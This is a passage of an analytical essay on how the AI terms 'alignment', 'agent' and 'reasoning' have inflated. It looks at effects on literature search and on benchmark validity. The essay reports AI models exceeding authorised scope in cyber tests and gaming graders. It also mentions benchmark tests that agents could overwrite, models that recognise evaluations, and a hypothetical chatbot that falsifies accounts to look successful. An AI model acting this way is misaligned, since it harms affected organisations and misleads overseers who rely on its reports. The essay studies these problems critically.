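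Experience with these systems gives some support to the older worry. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially on tasks that are hard to check. This is one researcher's impression, but one would expect it from training on the judgements of people who can't check everything.

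A test of alignment in the narrow sense is evidence about alignment in the older senses only if systems that are aligned in one sense tend to be aligned in the others. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those benchmarks. Scores on some safety benchmarks also mostly reflect general capability.

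### One chatbot, different verdicts

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot to find out why the accounts are £300 short. The chatbot can't find the reason, so it enters £300 as "bank charges" to make the totals match, and writes a clear, friendly summary. A rater prefers this answer to one that admits failure, because it appears to have solved the problem. The chatbot is aligned in the preference sense, and training will make such answers more likely. But it is misaligned in the intent sense, because the shopkeeper wanted to know where the money went and the chatbot was only trying to make the totals match.

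Suppose the chatbot had instead misread a smudged receipt and mistaken the £300 for bank charges. It would make the same entry, write the same summary and get the same reward, but by Christiano's definition it would be aligned, like the assistant that bought apples. Nobody could tell from the answer alone which of the two cases had occurred.

The shopkeeper might also have stolen the £300 from a business partner and want the chatbot to hide the theft. A chatbot that hides it is aligned with the shopkeeper's intent but not with human values in Russell's sense. Raters would probably mark it down too if their guidelines mentioned harm.

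Real incidents have raised the same difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. If a model believes what it was told and attacks what it takes to be a simulated target, it is arguably mistaken about the world but still trying to do what its testers want. Anthropic made roughly this argument in a letter to Congress, calling such incidents a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked the letter back and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have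 handled the matter better.

The UK AI Security Institute enabled internet access on purpose when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, so a configuration error can't explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the model was still trying to retrieve the data, it was pursuing its testers' stated goal by means they hadn't approved, and the 2018 definition doesn't clearly settle whether that counts as trying to do what they wanted. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, avoids this problem by defining misalignment by a system's behaviour. Under that definition, we can call the incident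 misalignment without knowing what the model was trying to do, but the label is then less useful for predicting what the model will do next.

### Low risk without evidence of alignment

In these assessments and in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic uses "alignment" in a sense much closer to the older ones than to the one based on raters' preferences. The report divides its assessment of the danger from misalignment into separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive kinds. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low.

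METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

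These judgements are compatible because risk depends on several things at once. In simplified form,

risk = P(misaligned) × P(capable of catastrophe, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if both).

In an invented example, one model has a 50% chance of being misaligned and a 0.2% chance of being capable enough, while a second has a 0.2% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of being capable enough. If safeguards fail half the time, each model poses a risk of 0.05%, so someone who sees only that figure can't tell which model is which. If the first model's successor has the same safeguards and is as likely to be misaligned, but has a 50% chance of being capable enough, its risk is 12.5%.

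Low risk is weak evidence of alignment when limited capability alone could explain it. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence, since a misaligned model may have been unable to cause one.

The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. These limits are a reason to be cautious about METR's agreement that the risk is low. They weaken its complaint about the evidence less, because a company that wants to show its models are aligned would presumably put its best evidence in the report. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

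Anthropic's case against hidden misalignment relies partly on behavioural tests of its models, and the company acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) highlights a figure that Anthropic published for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected one of its choices. Anthropic gave little indication of how the model would otherwise have behaved, so it is hard to know how much to discount the model's good results.

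In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, partly because their capabilities were limited, but thought that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed. Reassurance based on limited capability has to be reassessed for each more capable model. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

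## Effects on searching the literature

Researchers mostly find earlier work by typing words into a database, so a change in what people call things changes what they find. The usual way to judge a search is by its precision, the share of the results that are relevant, and its recall, the share of the relevant papers that it finds:

precision = relevant papers found / all papers found

recall = relevant papers found / all relevant papers.

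Suppose a researcher wants to know how several programs can coordinate their work. Of the 40 papers on this question in a database, 20 recent ones use the term "agentic AI" and 20 older ones use "multi-agent systems". A search for "agentic AI" returns the 20 recent papers and 5 irrelevant ones. Then the term becomes popular, and 75 papers about single chatbots and fixed workflows use it too, so the same search returns 100 papers. Adding the older term to the search brings in the 20 missing papers, but also 130 on subjects such as traffic simulation.

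| Search | Results | Relevant | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "agentic AI", before the term spreads | 25 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| "agentic AI", after the term spreads | 100 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| "agentic AI" or "multi-agent systems" | 250 | 40 | 16% | 100% |

Researchers will notice low precision because they have to read many irrelevant abstracts. Low recall is much harder to notice because the missing papers don't appear in the results. Someone who ran the search before the term spread would have been satisfied with the results despite missing half the literature.

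### One word for unrelated methods

Searches for "alignment" have low precision because the word has other technical meanings. Geneticists align DNA sequences to find the stretches that match. Translation researchers align sentences with their translations, word by word. Researchers who work with images and text align the two by training a model to represent a picture and its caption in similar ways.

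In computational linguistics, "alignment" was until recently most closely associated with translation. Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein (2022), in *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence*, sorted the vocabulary of papers in that field into 20 topics by which words tend to occur together. "Alignment" was among the top words of one topic, along with "translation", "source", "target" and "parallel".

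A search for "alignment" also returns papers from genetics and translation research. This is not terminology inflation, since those fields did not take the word from AI safety to borrow its prestige. Adding "language model" to the search helps less than it used to, because researchers now apply language models to translation, images and protein sequences. Inflation adds to the problem within AI safety, where someone looking for work on the goals of superhuman systems also has to sift through papers on training chatbots to please raters. Searching for a phrase such as "value alignment" narrows the results but misses relevant papers that only use "alignment".

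"Agent" is an equally poor search term. Economists use it for almost any actor, as LaCroix and colleagues point out, and biologists build "agent-based models", which simulate individual animals or cells.

### Old research under a new name

People who worked on agents before language models complain mainly about low recall. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) argues that "agentic AI" is often just a buzzword for AI agents, and "multiagentic AI" one for multi-agent systems, though some companies respect the older terms. In 1996, an organisation called FIPA began issuing standards for communication between agents. The field has had a main conference since 2002, and by 2010 its researchers had partly solved problems of negotiation, trust and coordination. Botti worries that newcomers will reinvent this work.

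*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) lists ten ideas from older research on agents. According to the paper, agentic AI lacks or rarely uses six of them, including negotiation, reputation and voting, and has weak versions of the other four. One of its examples shows what might be lost. Suppose you want to avoid a visitor, so your software agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. You want an answer only if the host's agent can look it up, not if it has to ask the visitor and reveal your interest. Older agent languages had separate request types for these two cases, but agents that communicate in ordinary English can easily confuse them.

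Bădică and colleagues cite another paper from 2025, by La Malfa and others, with the title *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. So the complaint is fairly common, but most of it comes from people whose own work is at stake. (Dignum and Dignum are frank about this, and accept that their community failed to communicate its results.)

Some recent papers do acknowledge the older work. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), an early survey, describes multi-agent systems as an established research domain. Researchers who know the older work may also have reasons to set most of it aside. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) keeps the classical terms as labels for the parts of a system but drops the theorems that went with them, because researchers can measure only how a system built on language models behaves when it runs.

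Citation counts could show how much older work newcomers overlook, but nobody seems to have published any, and Botti and the Dignums rely on conceptual arguments rather than citation data. A simple count would be hard to interpret anyway, because researchers in different fields often ignore each other's work even when they use the same name for it. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) reports that, among biology papers that use such models, 86% of citations in ecology stayed within ecology and 84% of those in epidemiology stayed within epidemiology. A better test would compare recent papers on the same problem, some labelled "agentic AI" and some "multi-agent systems". If the first group cited the older work much less, the label would be a plausible cause, although authors who already know the older field are also more likely to use its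 name.

Petrova and colleagues counted publications by term. "Agent communication language", a term from the FIPA years, peaked in 2003 at about 44 per 100,000 computer science publications. "Semantic web service", which comes from a project to label the web's data so that programs could interpret it, peaked in 2008 at about 143. "Agentic AI" had passed both by 2025. A search for the newest term alone would miss most of the work from the two earlier periods, which also aimed at programs that act for people online.

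Even estimates of the field's current size depend on the search terms. Petrova and colleagues tried several queries for the era of language models, and the results for early 2026 ranged from 680 to 1,444 per 100,000.

### What reviewers had to do in 2026

Researchers who review a field keep records of their searches, and these records are the best evidence of how the vocabulary hinders searching. For *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, Zhang and Chang (2026) searched for studies in which developers had replaced one decision-making part of an agent, such as the part that picks a tool. Their first query of the preprint server arXiv required a word for each of four things: agents, language models, the decision and the outcome. It returned 4,656 records, of which they kept 134.

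They then added more search terms for the decision and dropped the requirement for an outcome. The expanded query returned 15,292 records, including 10,518 they hadn't seen, and they kept 125 of the new ones. The first query had therefore found only 134 (52%) of the 259 studies that the two queries found together. The share of records they kept also fell, from 2.9% in the first round to 1.2% of the new records in the second.

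Inflated terminology only partly explains the number of irrelevant results. Any narrow question in a large field produces many of them, and dropping the outcome terms would have enlarged the search whatever researchers called their agents. But Zhang and Chang needed extra search terms for the same kinds of decision, which suggests that researchers haven't settled on names for them.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways to tell how far one can trust an agent. The word "agent" alone wasn't enough, so they also accepted "tool use", "retrieval", "multi-step reasoning" and "multi-agent". Searches of five databases gave 2,405 records, or 1,736 without duplicates, and the review ended up with 120 core papers. Relevance was also hard to judge. Two people independently sorted 717 papers into core, background and irrelevant, and agreed on only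 75% of them, even though 143 were decoys on unrelated subjects.

Reviewers can't calculate recall directly because nobody knows how many relevant papers exist. Instead, they collect papers they already know to be relevant and check how many their search covers. Lin and colleagues took 83 such papers from the reference lists of two similar surveys. Their review covered 79, a relative recall of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.98). Zhang and Chang found 145 of 146 known studies, but they had chosen their search terms partly by looking at known studies that earlier searches had missed. They say the figure is not an independent estimate.

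Relative recall is least informative when older work on the same topic uses a different name. Suppose the researcher in the invented example above checks the search for "agentic AI" against a list from a recent survey whose author also searched for "agentic AI". The search would find all 20 papers on the list, so relative recall would be 100%, although true recall is 50%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms and categories may share blind spots.

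The researchers also looked for papers they had missed, using new queries that avoided the names of their own categories. Their earlier search had found almost nothing on training a small model to copy a larger agent while keeping its confidence estimates accurate. The new search found a paper that did something close to this, so they narrowed their claim about what was missing. A student looking for a thesis topic could easily have accepted the broader claim.

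Other reviewers start from existing surveys. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) combined the papers from three surveys with the results of a search for "large language model" and "agent", and kept 106 papers. This saves effort, but a paper that the surveys missed will still be missed unless it contains both search terms.

### Measuring how words drift

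Researchers can measure some of these changes in vocabulary with a program that processes a large amount of text and gives each word a vector, which is a list of numbers. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers train the program separately on the text of each period and compare the vectors.

Zhu, Xu and Rudzicz (2020) did this in *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* with 37,464 AI papers from 2007 to 2016. One can't compare a word's vector from 2007 directly with its vector from 2016, because each round of training arranges the words differently, like two maps of the same town with north in different places. For each year *t*, the researchers therefore looked for the matrix *Q* that minimises

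‖W₀ − WₜQ‖,

where *W*ₜ holds the vectors for that year and *W*₀ holds vectors trained on all the years together. Multiplying by *Q* turns each year's map to match the common one.

They then measured where a word *w* lies between two reference words, *a* and *b*:

d = log [cos(w, a) / cos(w, b)].

The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. In an invented example where "deep" has a cosine of 0.2 with "rigorous" and 0.6 with "neural", *d* is log(1/3), or about −1.1. The minus sign means "deep" is closer to "neural". A straight line fitted to the yearly values of *d* shows which way the word is moving and how fast.

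"Deep" moved from "rigorous" towards "neural", with a jump in 2012, when a neural network won a famous image recognition contest by a wide margin. "Learn" moved from "know" towards "predict", though less than a tenth as fast. This fits the idea that specialists gradually stop noticing the everyday sense of a word they use all the time. "Novel" moved from "good" towards "new". Zhu and colleagues couldn't tell whether overuse had weakened the word or authors had started using it more because it had already weakened.

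This method gives each word only one vector per year, which blurs together all the senses in use. Soni and colleagues avoided the problem by giving a separate vector to every *occurrence* of a word in 36,645 computational linguistics papers from 1990 to 2019. For each possible turning point they compared the average vector before it, with components *a*ᵢ, and the average after it, with components *b*ᵢ. In simplified form, the score is

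r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / sᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is how much that component varies across all uses of the word. Dividing by it stops words with very variable uses from looking as though they had changed. The full score also gives less weight to rare words.

Soni and colleagues found 2,910 changes in word meaning. One of the largest was in "attention", around 2015. Earlier authors wrote that a problem had received "increased attention", while later ones wrote about "attention weights", which control how much a neural network draws on each word of its input. "Attention" also became 13 times as frequent.

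Neither study tells us much about "reasoning", "agent" or "alignment", because the words weren't among those Zhu and colleagues tested or the examples Soni and colleagues highlighted, and both collections of papers end before ChatGPT. Newer work has better tools but studies other kinds of text. *DHPLT* (2026) tracks words in web text. Its nearest neighbours for "AI" were "multiplayer" and "NPCs" (computer-controlled characters in video games) in 2011–2015, "chatbots" and "IoT" in 2020–2021, and "generative" from 2024. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) measures drift in what AI agents write to each other, using a method that trains every period against a common reference and so needs no mapping afterwards. No one seems to have published a measurement of the three words in recent AI papers, although it wouldn't be hard to make one. For instance,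 one could track over time whether "agent" is closer to "negotiation" or "tool", or whether "alignment" is closer to "translation" or "safety".

A study of how word vectors change over time would measure drift, which isn't the same as inflation. A word's vector changes when people use the word in new contexts, whether or not they have lowered the standard for applying it. A word can also inflate while its vector stays the same. This would happen if vendors described simple chatbots in the same sentences that researchers once used for capable agents. Establishing inflation still requires comparing what the systems can do.

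### Remedies

Following citations helps when terminology varies, because a paper can cite another even if the two use different terms for their subject. Petrova and colleagues searched this way because the three communities they cover publish in different places, which makes an exhaustive keyword search difficult. They started from the best-known works of each community, including Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 survey of agents, and looked for later papers that cited them. They also ran keyword searches.

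*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) tested how many of the references in each of 250 computer science papers an automated search could recover. With keyword search, recall never got much above 15%, even with about 100,000 results. When the system also followed the references of the papers it had found, recall passed 80% within 10,000 results.

That is a big improvement, but few people would read 10,000 abstracts to find about 30 papers. The test also favours citation tracing, because the papers it counts as correct are citations. An AI judge rated only 51% of the authors' references as at least moderately relevant, and authors cited themselves or their co-authors about 2.5 times as often as the best automated rankings did. Some of the low-rated references were reasonable, such as those crediting a standard algorithm. But if authors partly cite people they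 know, a search that follows their citations will tend to stay within the same groups of researchers.

The limits of citation tracing matter most for the older work on agents. If recent papers never cite that work, following their references will never lead to it. One paper that cites both the older and the recent work is enough to connect them, so a historical survey like Petrova's is unusually useful. Without such a paper, the searcher has to know at least one older paper to start from.

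Search by meaning compares vectors for whole passages instead of matching words. It should rank a paper on "multi-agent coordination" high for a question about agentic AI, and a paper on DNA low for a question about AI safety. In Sahu and colleagues' test it produced the best short lists, with about 17% of the top 20 results appearing in the paper's own references. But it ranked papers that citation tracing had already collected, so the test doesn't show how well it would find forgotten work by itself.

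Librarians have an older solution, the controlled vocabulary, in which indexers assign each paper terms from a fixed list, regardless of the author's wording. Medicine has had such a list for decades, and a searcher who picks the right heading finds papers on a topic whatever term they use for it. A similar list for AI would separate the senses of "alignment" well, but somebody would have to maintain and apply it, and AI researchers produce new terms and papers faster than indexers could easily handle. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* offers a lighter version, a shared set of terms that authors can use to describe their own systems, but it will help only if many of them adopt it.

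The easiest remedy is for authors to put the older name next to the new one in the abstract. A paper on "agentic AI" that also mentions "multi-agent systems" will turn up in searches for either, and its author can keep the fashionable title. This won't help searches for the new name find papers already published under the old one, but it will show newcomers which older term to search for.

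## Effects on reading benchmark results

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers usually name it after an ability, such as reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists have long had the same problem with personality tests, and they use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is named after. A model that does well on a reasoning test is in some sense good at reasoning if the test has high construct validity, but if the validity is low, even an accurate score may not measure reasoning at all.

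GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that helped to popularise chain-of-thought prompting, shows how readers draw broad claims from a score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (giving short answers to word problems) and a metric (whether the answer exactly matches the correct one). Operationalisation goes from the phenomenon to the task and metric, while readers work back from the score to the phenomenon. If a model gets 90%, they infer that it would get about 90% on similar questions, then that it is good at school mathematics, then that it is good at mathematical reasoning, and finally that it can reason.

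Each of these steps needs its own evidence. The first assumes that the questions are typical and that the model didn't see them during training. The last assumes that skill at word problems carries over to other tasks, such as legal argument. The word "reasoning" in a benchmark's name acts as a wishful mnemonic, making it easy to go straight from the score to the last step. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use it to support claims about logical reasoning.

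### What 445 benchmark papers define

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often researchers justify these steps. Of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts read the papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each one. A second expert checked 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

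Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks and alignment of 8.1%. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the experts considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Many abilities also combined several smaller ones. For example, one benchmark's "agentic capabilities" required recognising the user's intent, producing output in a set format, and "alignment", so interpreting its score requires working out what both "agentic" and "alignment" mean.

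Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The lack of statistics matters because small differences are often luck. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a rival model that scores 83% may be no better, even if it gets a headline for "reasoning" better.

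Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations are to define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models having seen the questions, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. The advice on definitions would do the most to reduce terminology inflation. It includes stating what does not count as the phenomenon (for example, repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning) and measuring the parts of a combined ability separately.

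The review covers what researchers wrote about their benchmarks, so a good benchmark described in a careless paper would look worse than it is. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference. But it shows that readers often can't check whether a score is evidence of an ability, because the paper doesn't explain how the two are connected.

### Reasoning: the same problem with different details

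If a model solves a problem by reasoning, changing details that don't affect the method shouldn't affect its accuracy much. In 2024, an Apple team led by Iman Mirzadeh tested this by turning GSM8K questions into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Models tended to do worse when only the numbers changed. The team also added irrelevant remarks to questions, such as a note that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five kiwis, and accuracy on questions with irrelevant remarks fell by up to 65%.

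Other researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, and models again did significantly worse. Bean and colleagues think this is probably because the original questions were in the training data. If so, the inference fails at its first step, since the score doesn't even predict performance on similar questions. The kiwi result is a different problem, because a model that subtracts the small kiwis may never have seen the question. It seems to rely instead on a habit of using every number in a word problem.

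Exams written for people can also mislead when used to test models. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because students can't use calculators. A good score therefore doesn't show how well a model handles awkward numbers.

These results are about older models, and in mathematics the proofs of 2026 are now better evidence. A model can't have memorised the answer to an open problem, so solving one is a stricter test than answering a familiar question with the numbers changed. In most other fields, people still have to rely on benchmarks.

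Another question is whether reasoning benchmarks measure something different from other benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks in their main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order and agree less with a knowledge benchmark.

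In fact, benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge often agreed with each other as much as benchmarks with the same label did. The researchers then looked at individual questions using a standard model from educational testing,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(d − a)),

where *a* is a model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the question. They compared two versions, one that gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks in a pair and one that gave it a separate ability for each. Separate abilities barely improved the predictions for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. The gain was 0.011 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For two reasoning benchmarks it was slightly larger, at 0.016.

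Desai and colleagues' result means that a higher rank on a reasoning benchmark is poor evidence that a model is better at reasoning in particular. It doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Larger models with more training may improve at both for separate reasons, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability.

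Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between results about twice as strongly as a shared label did. A model might therefore look good at "reasoning" partly because it is good at multiple-choice questions.

### Agents: credit for doing nothing

Agent benchmarks are harder to mark because an agent can change files, book tickets or write programs, and the marking program has to check whether it succeeded. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a trustworthy score. The first, task validity, is that an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second, outcome validity, is that the marking program should report success if and only if the agent completed the task.

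τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, failed badly. Some of its customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent should refuse, which leaves the booking database unchanged. The benchmark checked the database, so it also gave full marks to an agent that did nothing at all. Such tasks made up 38% of the airline section. A program that returned empty responses therefore scored 38%, beating an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

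A program that never acts outscored a real agent on a test of agents, though it doesn't meet even the loosest definition of one. An agent may still have deserved the 38 points that the program got for doing nothing, if it read the rules and refused properly, but its total score doesn't show whether it did. Suppose two agents each get 50 of 100 tasks right, and 38 of the tasks are impossible. One gets all 38 impossible tasks right and 12 of the other 62, while the second gets 20 of the impossible tasks right and 30 of the others. Most customers would much prefer the second agent for ordinary requests, but both have the same total score. Reporting the two kinds of task separately, along with the score of a program that does nothing, would fix most of this problem.

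Zhu and colleagues turned their conditions into a checklist, added a third part on how researchers report results, and applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, without doing any of the work, because it could overwrite the tests in a password-protected archive without the password. It could, for instance, replace them with a test that checks whether 1 equals 1. KernelBench overestimated how often agents wrote correct code for graphics chips by 31 percentage points, because it varied the numbers it fed to the code but not their arrangement.

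Some benchmark errors made agents look worse than they were. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer. Thirteen of the 46 tasks in its web browser section had stopped working because real websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

Most of these are programming mistakes that would exist whatever researchers called the benchmark. The label makes them more misleading, because a reader who sees "agent performance: 38%" has no reason to suspect that the agent did nothing. Such mistakes are fairly easy to correct once found. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, they found that it credited agents for including a "sleep" command in a database attack, whether or not the command ran. Their corrections removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

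### Alignment: safety scores that follow capability

A benchmark can work as its designers intended and still have a misleading name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. They use the term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

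Their method starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K. They rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1, which stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating. They then find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. If *B*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, the model's general capability score is

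cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ.

For chat models, a single measure of overall capability accounted for about 71% of the variation in all the capability scores. The researchers scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each one correlated with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in reverse order, and 0 means there is no relationship.

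| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences | 0.62 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
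| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench looks much like another capability test. A company could report a higher alignment score by training a larger model, without doing anything specifically for safety. About half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. The sycophancy test did not, because more capable models did worse on it.

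The choice of metric can matter as much as the name. When a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to its answers, about 70% of them are correct. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy among language models, because the score also improves when more answers are correct. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20, but researchers could report either measure as "calibration".

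A safety property can still matter when it correlates highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in one respect, even if it improved only because it is more capable. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers have less need to work on problems that larger models will solve anyway. They also say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. Their two alignment benchmarks measure which answers are preferred by people, or by AI judges imitating them. Most alignment theory is about whether a very capable system would pursue the right goals, which neither benchmark measures. Ren and colleagues rightly point out that current alignment benchmarks would miss a system that pursued the wrong goals, but that is a reason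 to build better tests and doesn't count against the theory.

Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone publishing a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They also criticised developers, including Google DeepMind, for reporting as a safety result a part of the BBQ bias benchmark that mostly tracks capability. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that companies releasing models often reported BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, though it agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or simply because it reasons badly.

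Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. For refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, the correlation between two benchmarks was frequently close to zero or negative. They don't treat this as proof that the tests are bad, since it might be because safety has many parts. But a buyer who reads that a model did well on "refusal" can't assume it would do well on another refusal test.

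### Time horizons: naming a measure after the task

Another option is to describe what a model did instead of naming an ability. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR gives people with relevant expertise a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the tasks to an AI model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. In simplified form, the probability that it completes a task that takes people a time *t* is

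P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where *h* is the time horizon and β is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 24 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 6 hours.

This measure doesn't require anyone to agree on what "reasoning" or "agent" means. It is defined by the kind of task, the human effort and the success rate, so a critic can object to any of them. The 2025 paper reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities were still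 improving exponentially.

People still misread AI models' time horizons. A five-hour horizon means that a model could do work that would take a person five hours, and the model is usually much faster. METR (2026) warned in January that it does not mean the model can work alone for five hours. The figure is also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them.

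The choice of curve adds further uncertainty. In March, before the November update added longer tasks, METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Someone who cares about reliable work might therefore draw a different conclusion from the same test results.

The bigger problem is extending the result to other kinds of work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, a much broader claim than one about software tasks. Even within software, METR noted in 2025 that AI systems often wrote code that scored well but wasn't ready for use. The November tests included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations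 useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

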